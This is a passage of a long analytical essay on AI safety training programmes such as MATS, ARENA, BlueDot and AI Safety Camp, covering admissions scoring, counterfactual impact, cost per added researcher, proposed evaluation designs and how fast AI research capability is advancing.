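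Changing the relevance multipliers hardly helped either. This suggests that mentors also favor the direct experience that the formula rewards, but it is little evidence of whether people from distant fields do worse research once admitted. MATS can't easily find out, because it uses the formula to reject many of them before they can do any.

### What central review gains and loses

In the seventh and eighth MATS cohorts, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added some central review for the ninth cohort and first used a fully central system for the tenth, in summer 2026. Completed applications meanwhile rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to about 2,200, according to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*.

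The central cut mainly saves mentors' time. Even after it, 46 streams received about 9,100 applications, or roughly 200 each. At ten minutes per application, a mentor would need 33 hours to read one stream's applications, nearly three times the 12-hour minimum for meetings with one fellow over the whole programme. Without the cut, the load would have been about twice as large, assuming the other applicants had applied to as many streams each.

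The language model's advice on individual streams was less useful. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended "advance" for 98% of the applications that mentors later ranked, but also for 91% of all applications, so it was unlikely to miss many good ones. Mentors ranked 6% of the applications labelled "strong advance", 2% of those labelled "lean advance" and under 1% of those labelled "reject". The labels are somewhat informative, but a mentor still has to read the applications.

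The main drawback of using one formula is that mentors want different kinds of applicants. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compared the applicants that mentors ranked in three groups of streams. Mentors in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, strongly favoured mathematics and research skills. Those who work on controlling and overseeing AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. In streams that test models for dangerous abilities, applicants with higher soft-skills grades did slightly worse. A gifted mathematician who is a poor engineer could suit an interpretability mentor very well but still miss the central cut-off.

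Individual mentors differed even more. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* measured how closely each stream's ranking followed the central score, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The results ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. Most streams ranked between 5 and 13 people, so some of this spread is due to chance.

Central review might miss some capable applicants. Neel Nanda runs his own selection for his stream, using a work test that takes about 12 hours of research. Twenty-three of his trainees also went through the general process in summer 2026, and 14 failed the central cut. Mentors still ranked eight of those 14, perhaps through Nanda's own process, according to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* A long research task probably reveals abilities that a CV doesn't, but mentors couldn't read the results from 2,200 people.

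MATS also advanced 14 applicants who had failed the central cut but scored in the top tenth on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, or 36%, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to keep some alternative ways to qualify.

A higher cut-off would carry the same risk. The analysis recommends dropping roughly the lowest third of empirical applicants at the mentor stage, on the grounds that mentors almost never rank them. But the table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* implies that mentors ranked 32 people from the lowest 30%, a quarter of all the empirical applicants they ranked. Some of the 32 may have come in by side routes, but a simple cut-off there would have lost MATS good candidates.

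### Do application scores predict later performance?

The central score predicts whom mentors choose. According to *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, if one ranked and one unranked applicant are compared, the ranked one has the higher score 82% of the time across all empirical applicants. That figure is partly circular, since people with low scores rarely reached a mentor. Among applicants who did reach a mentor, it falls to 68%. Mentors' choices are themselves guesses about how applicants will perform.

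MATS has better evidence from earlier cohorts, because mentors rated their fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared these ratings with test results, education and reviewers' grades from the applications. In the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Each calculation used several predictors and only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the fit is luck and the true figures are probably lower.

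The coding test, run by CodeSignal, was the worst predictor of mentors' later ratings. In all three cohorts, applicants with high scores were clearly more likely to get in, but *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between their scores and those ratings. MATS's analysis concludes that the program should drop the test or give it less weight.

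The test MATS uses in admissions may be good at identifying applicants who would have struggled, even if it is useless for ranking the people who got in. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and most of them did well on the test, so their scores varied too little to account for much of the difference in their ratings. Those admitted despite a low score presumably had compensating strengths. To find out whether the test identifies weaker applicants, MATS would have to admit some low scorers at random, which would use up scarce places.

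The only outside check on the 2026 formula has the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI run a joint stream with its own five-hour engineering test, which 87 applicants completed. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports almost no correlation between their MATS scores and their test results (0.05, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26). All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so this is weak evidence against the formula, but there is no stronger evidence in its favor.

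An early comparison with human reviewers was also discouraging. A language model sorted the skills on old CVs by level of expertise, and the number of skills at each level explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Grades that human reviewers gave the same fellows in the earlier central review explained 16–18%. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* rightly calls the comparison unfair to the new system, which uses much more than these counts. But the comparison gives MATS no reason to think that the model's grades are better than a person's.

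Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors base them all on one overall impression. Mentors also chose the fellows they later rated. The average rating barely changed, from 7.2 out of 10 in the sixth cohort to 7.5 in the ninth. However, *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that 40% of fellows in the ninth cohort were rated 8 or higher, compared with 22–33% in earlier cohorts. Partly centralized review may have helped, or MATS may have collected and combined the ratings differently.

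As of May 2026, nobody had rated the summer fellows, who were the first that MATS chose with the formula. MATS has already changed the process. For the winter 2027 cohort, all applicants took a 20-minute reasoning test, and empirical applicants also took standard assessments of technical skill and research judgement before they applied to streams. The technical assessment is another coding test, which takes three to five hours.

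## Do the training programmes add researchers who would not have entered anyway?

Most alumni of the best-known fellowships appear to work in AI safety, but nobody has measured how many would have entered the field without a fellowship. A high placement rate may mean that a programme changes people's careers, or only that it selects people who would have entered anyway. Even when a programme does change someone's career, the field gains no additional researcher if that person takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had.

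In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) reviewed the results published by 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures, and one gave the full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

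### Where do MATS alumni work?

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently.

The 72 MATS alumni who responded were 46% of the total of about 157, so about 85 did not respond. The true share among all alumni depends on what those 85 were doing.

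| Non-respondents working on alignment | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 63% |
| 78%, as among respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Of the 157 people surveyed, 56 (36%) responded and had worked on alignment. If all 85 non-respondents had too, the share would be 90%. The survey alone can't narrow that range. The true figure was probably below the 78% found among respondents, since people who had left the field had less reason to respond, though busy researchers ignore surveys too. These figures also count independent research, which is less secure than a job. If only jobs and internships count, the range is 22% to 76%.

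MATS also followed up with the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. MATS had selected these people for the extension, so their outcomes were probably better than the average fellow's.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, of which MATS tabulated 106 by cohort. MATS's written conclusions put the share working at safety organisations at 50–80% or more, but its table gives 83–100% for every cohort, or about 95% overall. The table also lists 50–100% of each cohort at frontier labs, or 86 people in total, one more than all the technical safety staff McAleese counted at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone on Anthropic's safety team could reasonably belong in both categories, and some alumni do other work at labs, but a coding error is the more likely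 explanation. Neither share is usable until MATS corrects the table.

The survey also asked how MATS had helped people's careers. In the table, 32 respondents cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from staff. MATS concludes that contacts and résumés dominate and that alumni name skills less often, but skills were narrowly the most common answer. The difference matters because a better résumé or reference mainly helps someone beat other applicants, while better skills make them more useful to an employer.

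In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS claims that it has had 446 fellows so far and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. It doesn't explain how it arrived at the 80%. If the figure comes from the 2025 survey, whose 123 respondents are 28% of 446, then non-response alone means the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 94%. If MATS looked people up online instead, the figure is much more reliable.

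### Did MATS change their careers?

The only published evidence on this is what alumni believe. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% must be a share of those who had. MATS doesn't report the two answers separately, and "possibly" is weak evidence that the programme made the difference. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

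In another answer, thirty per cent of fellows said they would have come without any stipend, which suggests that many were already committed. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment, in which case MATS may be measuring how well it selects fellows rather than how much it helps them. That is plausible, but some of these fellows may have had savings or a job to go back to, and all answered after they had seen what the programme was worth.

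Individual cases are sometimes more convincing. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of his organisation, Apollo Research. The founder of Timaeus, another research group, thought its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. One alumnus said MATS had led to a career in technical research, but wasn't sure this was a good thing.

Ryan Kidd, replying to Thomas-Walters, said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that counterfactual hiring is not its whole purpose. He also argued that fellows who could get a good safety job straight away would take it, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious. This is a fair reason to think that fellows lacked such an offer when they applied, but it doesn't show that they would still have lacked one a year later.

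### What do BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and ARENA report?

BlueDot Impact has better evidence for its 2022 alignment course, because it asked applicants about their career plans before the course began. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* estimates that 18 of the 342 participants were working on AI safety when they joined. In 2024 BlueDot surveyed the participants and looked each one up online, which avoids most of the problem of non-response. It found 123 working on AI safety more or less full time, which is 36%, though BlueDot reports 37%.

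Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By this estimate, at most one in 17 participants entered the field because of the course.

The estimate could be too high or too low. ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety because of it. But some of the 85 had only tentative plans and might have dropped them without the course. BlueDot hasn't published how many of the 108 applicants to whom it made no offer now work in AI safety. If, say, a quarter do, most of the rise among participants had little to do with the course.

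BlueDot Impact's more recent claims are vaguer. Thomas-Walters found it advertising that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or explaining how it calculated the figure. On its course page, *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work in the field.

Of the 17 programmes, only AI Safety Camp has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) traced the careers of 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but did so afterwards, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, who might well have moved into safety on their own. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers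 had plausibly changed direction.

Arb also surveyed the camp's participants, and four of the 24 who replied, or 17%, called the camp pivotal. That rate depends heavily on who replied. If none of the other participants had changed course, the true rate would be four in 249, or 1.6%. Arb trusted the traced careers more and settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence, but with only eight cases, chance alone allows a range of about 4% to 15%. Kidd suspects that the camp paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had no such incentive. Holton and Yagudin, who carried out the study, disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp, so Arb was not a complete outsider.

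ARENA publishes a detailed report after each course, but the reports contain little about careers. ARENA surveyed all 29 participants in its January and February 2026 course at the start and on the last day. Their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10. Four were in hiring processes for safety jobs, one of them as a direct result of the course, and nearly all the others were applying or planned to. Participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them over nine weeks instead of four.

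These answers are good evidence that people liked the course and felt they had learned a lot. They can't show whether it changed anyone's career, because they record what people intended on the last day rather than what jobs they later took, and the starting score of 8.3 out of 10 was already high. ARENA judged its next course, in May and June 2026, by the same four criteria.

### How many researchers might a fellowship add?

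A simple calculation combines the three unknowns.

Added researchers = participants × (share who entered − share who would have entered anyway) × share of posts not taken from others

If 80% of 100 fellows enter the field, as MATS claims for its alumni, and 60% would have entered anyway, the fellowship causes 20 people to enter. If half of their posts would otherwise have gone unfilled or to someone clearly worse, it adds 100 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 10 researchers, although 80 of its alumni work in the field. The 60% and the half are guesses. The next table changes one input at a time.

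| Input changed | Range tried | Researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Share who entered | 70% to 90% | 5 to 15 |
| Share who would have entered anyway | 75% to 30% | 2.5 to 25 |
| Share of posts not taken from others | 25% to 100% | 5 to 20 |

The share of participants who would have entered the field anyway matters most, because nobody can look up what they would have done without the programme. A one-point error in the share who did enter has the same effect on the result, but a programme can avoid that error by checking what its alumni went on to do. If 80% of participants entered, and 70% rather than 60% would have done so anyway, the programme added half as many researchers as estimated.

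The share of participants who would have entered the field anyway is probably higher for a selective fellowship than for an introductory course. MATS marks down applicants whose experience is far from alignment research, so it tends to turn away the people whose careers it could change most. BlueDot and Arb estimated roughly 5 to 10 added entrants per 100 participants, without subtracting those who took posts that others would have filled. If half of the posts would have gone to equally good people, the estimate falls to between 3 and 5.

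There is even less evidence on such displacement. Thomas-Walters found none from any of the 17 programmes, and only one organisation that had examined anything close to it. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had recommended and was not otherwise considering. The easiest way to gather evidence that Thomas-Walters suggests is to ask hiring managers, when they hire, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. The answers would vary by role, since some posts are much harder to fill than others.

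Displacement also works differently for people who don't take an existing job. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and a founder creates jobs for other people. An independent researcher may take a grant that someone else would have received. A programme can also help employers by doing some of their screening, even if it adds no researchers.

The formula leaves out speed, which Kidd cares about most. If the fellowship gets the 60 people who would have entered anyway into the field six months earlier, it adds 30 years of work, or 15 if half of that displaces other people's work. The ten added researchers would contribute 100 years of work over ten-year careers, but only 30 over the next three years. Kidd expects AI to match people at most tasks within a few years. On that view, getting people into the field sooner is worth a good deal, though six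 months is a generous estimate given what alumni reported about their publications.

### What does an added researcher cost?

BlueDot spent roughly £440 per student in 2022, or about £150,000 for the whole course. If none of the 20 people it identified would have entered the field without the course, each cost about £7,500. Arb assumed an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000 for AI Safety Camp, 100 participants and a success rate of 5–10%, which gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Arb considered $12,000 to $30,000 the most reasonable range.

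ARENA and MATS have published no comparable estimates, so their rows below use the 20-point figure from the worked example. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA. ARENA reports that the first of its three courses up to February 2026 had 28 participants. If the grant paid for all three courses and each was the same size, it covered 84 people at about £9,700 each. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000. Housing, meals, travel and staff are additional costs.

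| Programme | Cost per participant | Share added | Cost per added entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | £440 | 6%, BlueDot's estimate | £7,500 |
| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | 5–10%, Arb's estimate | $6,000–60,000 |
| ARENA | £9,700 | 20%, assumed | £49,000 |
| MATS | $27,000 or more | 20%, assumed | $135,000 or more |

None of these figures accounts for displacement. If half of the posts would otherwise have gone to equally good people, every figure doubles. The table also makes introductory courses look cheaper than they are, because a BlueDot graduate may need ARENA and then MATS before anyone offers them a job, and all three programmes can count that person as a success. The money spent on MATS also pays for the research that fellows do during the programme.

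For comparison, Arb Research calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, spent about $53,000 a year on each person it paid to retrain and about $80,000 a year on each researcher it supported. By Arb's figures, training a newcomer through AI Safety Camp costs less than funding an established researcher for a year, but it is good value only if the field can use the newcomer.

### What test would settle it?

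The most practical test is a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who were barely admitted with those who were barely rejected. People a point apart on an application score are probably about equally able and committed, so if those admitted enter the field much more often, the programme probably made the difference. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) applies this method to test-score cut-offs at all 35 public universities in Texas. Barely admitted applicants were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those barely rejected, and eventually earned 8% more.

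Thomas-Walters proposes the same for AI safety. The main outcome would be full-time work in the field 18 months after the admission decision. The programmes already hold the scores, and LinkedIn shows where most people work, so nobody would have to answer a survey. A programme would need either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification for using their data this way.

The cut-off on MATS's central score is poorly suited to measuring the programme's effect, because the score only decided whose applications reached the mentors, and most applicants who got that far received no offer. If one in twenty applicants just above the cut-off got in, a fellowship that raised a fellow's chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points would produce a difference of only one point between applicants just above and just below it.

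A better comparison is between the 126 people with offers from MATS and the 63 on its waiting list. If 80% of those with offers and 60% of the waiting list ended up in the field, a study of one cohort would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference were only ten points, the chance would be about 25%, and MATS would have to combine four or five cohorts to detect it reliably. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

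Mentors preferred the applicants who got offers, so some of the gap between them and the rejected applicants would reflect ability, and the comparison would overstate the effect of MATS. A lottery would remove this bias. Mentors could rank applicants as they do now, and MATS could then fill, for example, the last 40 places at random from 80 applicants ranked nearly equal. With so few people, one lottery would reliably detect only a gap of more than about 25 percentage points, so MATS would have to repeat the lottery to detect a smaller one.

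Kidd's objections to a lottery are that mentors are unpaid and insist on choosing their own fellows, that weaker fellows would waste mentors' time, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections are serious, but they don't apply to looking up past applicants, which doesn't affect anyone's chance of a place and can begin with cohorts that finished years ago.

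Both designs also measure the effect only on people near the cut-off. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good, another training programme, thinks the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Those three would have been admitted under any cut-off, so neither design would measure the programme's effect on them. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. The result would therefore be most useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places, and less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

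Some rejected applicants will have joined another fellowship. A small gap between accepted and rejected applicants could then mean that MATS and its rivals are good substitutes for each other, even if fellowships as a whole make a large difference. To check this, a study would have to record what else each applicant did.

No programme in the audit had published either test. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal studies of MATS but hasn't released them. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, which includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It says it will aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

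## Does the field need more people, and of which kinds?

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, thinks the field could use many more researchers. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he considers how it could become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. He estimates that the number of researchers grows by about 25% a year, which would make the field six times larger over that period. A tenfold increase would require growth of 33% a year, and a hundredfold increase would require 78%.

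Kidd argues that newcomers have plenty to do. The areas he lists include methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and safeguards for models that anyone can download. He worries that safety work is falling behind because frontier AI companies have doubled or tripled in size each year. The comparison is only partly fair, because those companies can pay for managers and computing with investors' money, while most safety nonprofits depend on grants.

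Labs can also expand their safety work without new recruits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment at the company rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Some of the increase came from new hires, and some from existing researchers who moved from other work.

### Are researchers the people in short supply?

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. He concluded that technical organisations mainly lack senior people who can supervise others. These organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, more than on interviews, credentials or even publications. Some employers also found three-month fellowships too short to tell an independent researcher from one who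 does well only under close guidance.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much supervision limits growth. Suppose each senior researcher trains one new senior researcher every three years. Their number then doubles every three years, or grows by 26% a year. To grow tenfold in eight years, each would have to train about 1.4 new seniors every three years, and to grow a hundredfold, about 4.6. The starting rate is a guess, and the model leaves out senior people from other fields. Recruiting them is the quickest way to relieve the shortage.

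MATS distinguishes three kinds of worker. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, Connectors start new lines of research, and Amplifiers manage researchers and projects. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), a MATS study based on 31 interviews, found that large labs wanted experienced Iterators to clear a backlog of experiments. Iterators were still in strong demand in late 2025, but demand for Amplifiers was growing. In an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called recruiting Amplifiers the easiest improvement available to field-builders.

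Kidd also wants more founders. He thinks researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than founders, and that cautious grantmakers have slowed the growth of young organisations. People who worry about catastrophe also tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, unlike the typical founder. Kidd admits that his evidence is thin and that, as a founder himself, he has an interest in the matter. One commenter with long experience of judging grant applications agreed that more people should start organisations, but believed the best ones came from people who had also thought and written a lot about the problem. Without that understanding, founders have no good way to notice that their organisation is doing useless work, since there are no customers to complain.

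Clay (2025) argues in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, despite a broad consensus that other careers are more neglected. After a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, Clay spent six months applying to further fellowships without success. For policy work, employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, for example what powers an agency has or how Congress makes a law. They recommended placements in congressional offices and government agencies because much of this is hard to learn from reading.

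However, organisations do not seem to lack applicants for jobs outside research. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects post. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, yet posts in the field often stay empty for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

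Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that mainly test familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate has attended. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. Most of the professionals interviewed had volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject, so they may be unusually frustrated. Impressive experience doesn't guarantee good work either, as one organisation found when candidates with strong operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Still, when a post with hundreds of applicants stays unfilled, another recruitment drive is unlikely to help, but faster hiring and better ways to judge outside experience might.

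Training researchers still makes sense despite these shortages. Employers want people who can run experiments, and most future mentors are junior today. The case for more managers and founders also partly supports training more researchers, since research managers need researchers to manage.

### Does fast growth lower quality?

An influential 2022 memo opposed mass recruitment because it would dilute the quality of the field. Kidd replies that later programmes such as ARENA and MATS can keep high standards, forums can moderate weak posts, and funders can cut grants if the field grows too fast. Most talented people still work on something else, so newcomers need not be worse than those already in the field. Even if average quality fell, he expects the total amount of good work to rise.

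Growth also takes up experts' time. Mentoring one fellow for three hours a week over twelve weeks takes 36 hours. If a fellowship adds ten researchers for every 100 fellows, as in the earlier worked example, each added researcher takes 360 hours of mentoring, or nine working weeks. Mentoring the three-quarters of MATS fellows who stay for an extension, at the same rate, would raise that to between 24 and 38 weeks. That is a lot of an expert's time for someone who will need close supervision for years, though fellows also do useful research for their mentors during the fellowship.

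The commenter with grant-making experience worried instead that people who want to enter a prestigious field learn to imitate whatever its selectors look for, which makes good applicants harder to recognise. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure to lower standards, and pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. The commenter replied that a falling acceptance rate is what one would expect if more people were trying to get past the selectors. They also thought that the median MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts, and that half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

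Kidd rejected that last claim. He said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen while MATS had moved from theoretical work towards experiments. Fellows therefore spend less time reading about AI strategy, which he considers an improvement. MATS's own data support him only modestly, since the average rating barely rose and coding scores did not predict mentors' ratings. The commenter offered no data. They disagree largely about what makes a good researcher, but a short written test at the end of each cohort would at least show how many fellows can explain the risks.

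### What happens to new ideas in large fields?

The best-known evidence that growth can hold back a field comes from other sciences. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) gives two reasons to expect large fields to change more slowly. Readers with too many papers to follow judge new work by its relation to famous papers, so researchers stay close to what is already well known. Many new ideas also arrive at once and compete for attention, and few get enough to spread through the field.

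The citation data fit this account. The most-cited 1% of electrical engineering papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next year's rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

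Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive papers were. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the older work it built on. The first three columns below give their estimates, where "highly disruptive" means the top 5% on this measure. The last column is the number of papers multiplied by the share that are highly disruptive.

| Papers per year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number highly disruptive |
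|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers therefore has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. This partly supports Kidd, since the total rises while the average falls. But each additional paper contributes much less, and readers have to search through many more papers to find the good ones.

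Alignment is still a small field by these standards. Even under the Georgetown researchers' broad definition, AI safety produced only about 6,000 papers a year. But the share of disruptive papers falls by 22 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 papers a year, so crowding could begin well before alignment becomes a large field. It may have begun already, because alignment researchers also read and publish in machine learning, a very large field.

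The study does not prove that size is the cause. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information* considers the possibility that young fields instead explore many ideas, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. Size still had an effect after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. Molecular biology has had the same most-cited paper every year since 1982, but few people would call the field stagnant.

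Chu and Evans suggest rewarding fewer, deeper and more original papers, but they do not recommend having fewer scientists. A fellowship could follow this advice without admitting fewer people, by giving fellows more time for one project and not expecting everyone to publish. Funders and mentors can also steer many newcomers towards a few topics, whatever the size of the field.

### Do safety recruits end up speeding AI development?

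Some people enter the field to reduce the risks of AI and later do capability work, which makes models more powerful. Others stay in safety, but their work also improves AI products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly out of alignment research and made chatbots much more useful. According to MATS's interviews, engineers who build safety measures into models at frontier labs have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Doing this well also helps the company sell its model.

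Ordinary recruits probably have little effect on the pace of AI. The four labs in Glass.ai's count had more than 11,000 employees, so even if all 446 fellows MATS had trained before summer 2026 did capability work there, they would make up only about 4% of the staff. A few people can have a far larger effect. The same commenter pointed out that the most obvious founders to come out of AI safety are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. If concern about safety helped to create even one of these companies, the effect could outweigh that of hundreds of ordinary recruits.

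This is also an argument against encouraging founders indiscriminately. The commenter expected many young founders to end up selling AI labs practice tasks for training models. Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two.

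Making AI more trustworthy might also speed up its development. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares safety companies to the $300 billion cybersecurity industry, which made people willing to rely on the internet. It predicts that AI's growth will stall unless someone reduces the risks. The article presents this as a reason to start safety companies, but for anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, it is a reason not to start them. In a discussion of *AI safety needs startups*, one participant feared the day when AI stops making obvious mistakes. Another replied that labs are racing for money and national security and would race even if the mistakes continued, although fewer visible mistakes might slightly weaken public support for a pause.

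The commenter's harshest criticism was that safety researchers at labs have achieved little and come under pressure to understate the danger. Kidd thinks their work has some value, and he wants more of it because AI companies will keep growing whether or not safety researchers join them. This is a good reason to do safety work at a lab, but a weak one for taking any job there. Field-builders could reduce the risk by tracking which alumni move to capability work, but MATS's table of alumni at frontier labs does not distinguish those alumni from the ones who work on safety.

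### How much research can AI do?

All these arguments assume that research requires human researchers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models can choose experiments as well as human experts do. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts, and recruited 24 experts for comparison. The same AI coding agent ran the experiments for both people and models, so the results depended on the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

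Models were scored by how much computing they needed to match the best expert's result, with a score of 2 for needing half as much as the expert. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

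The test covers only part of a researcher's job. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and gave the models a clear score to improve. When two other models attempted four of the tasks without seeing the scoring method, their efficiency fell by about half. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 AI submissions they examined or in the experts' submissions, so the test gives no evidence that people are still more original.

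The evaluation group METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Designing tests is a large part of alignment research, so this weakness matters more to the field than to a software company.

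AI already does a good deal of the work inside labs. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The median researcher OpenAI surveyed said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months.

METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check these findings properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the release of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

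### Is there still time to train newcomers?

Someone who starts an introductory course in early 2027 and then goes through ARENA, MATS and a MATS extension might finish in the middle of 2028, which could be too late. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own results into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this an extrapolation, not a forecast. If dates like these are right, a student who starts now would have at most a few months to do useful work.

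Others expect much more time. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks at work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. If so, a student could have many years of useful work ahead.

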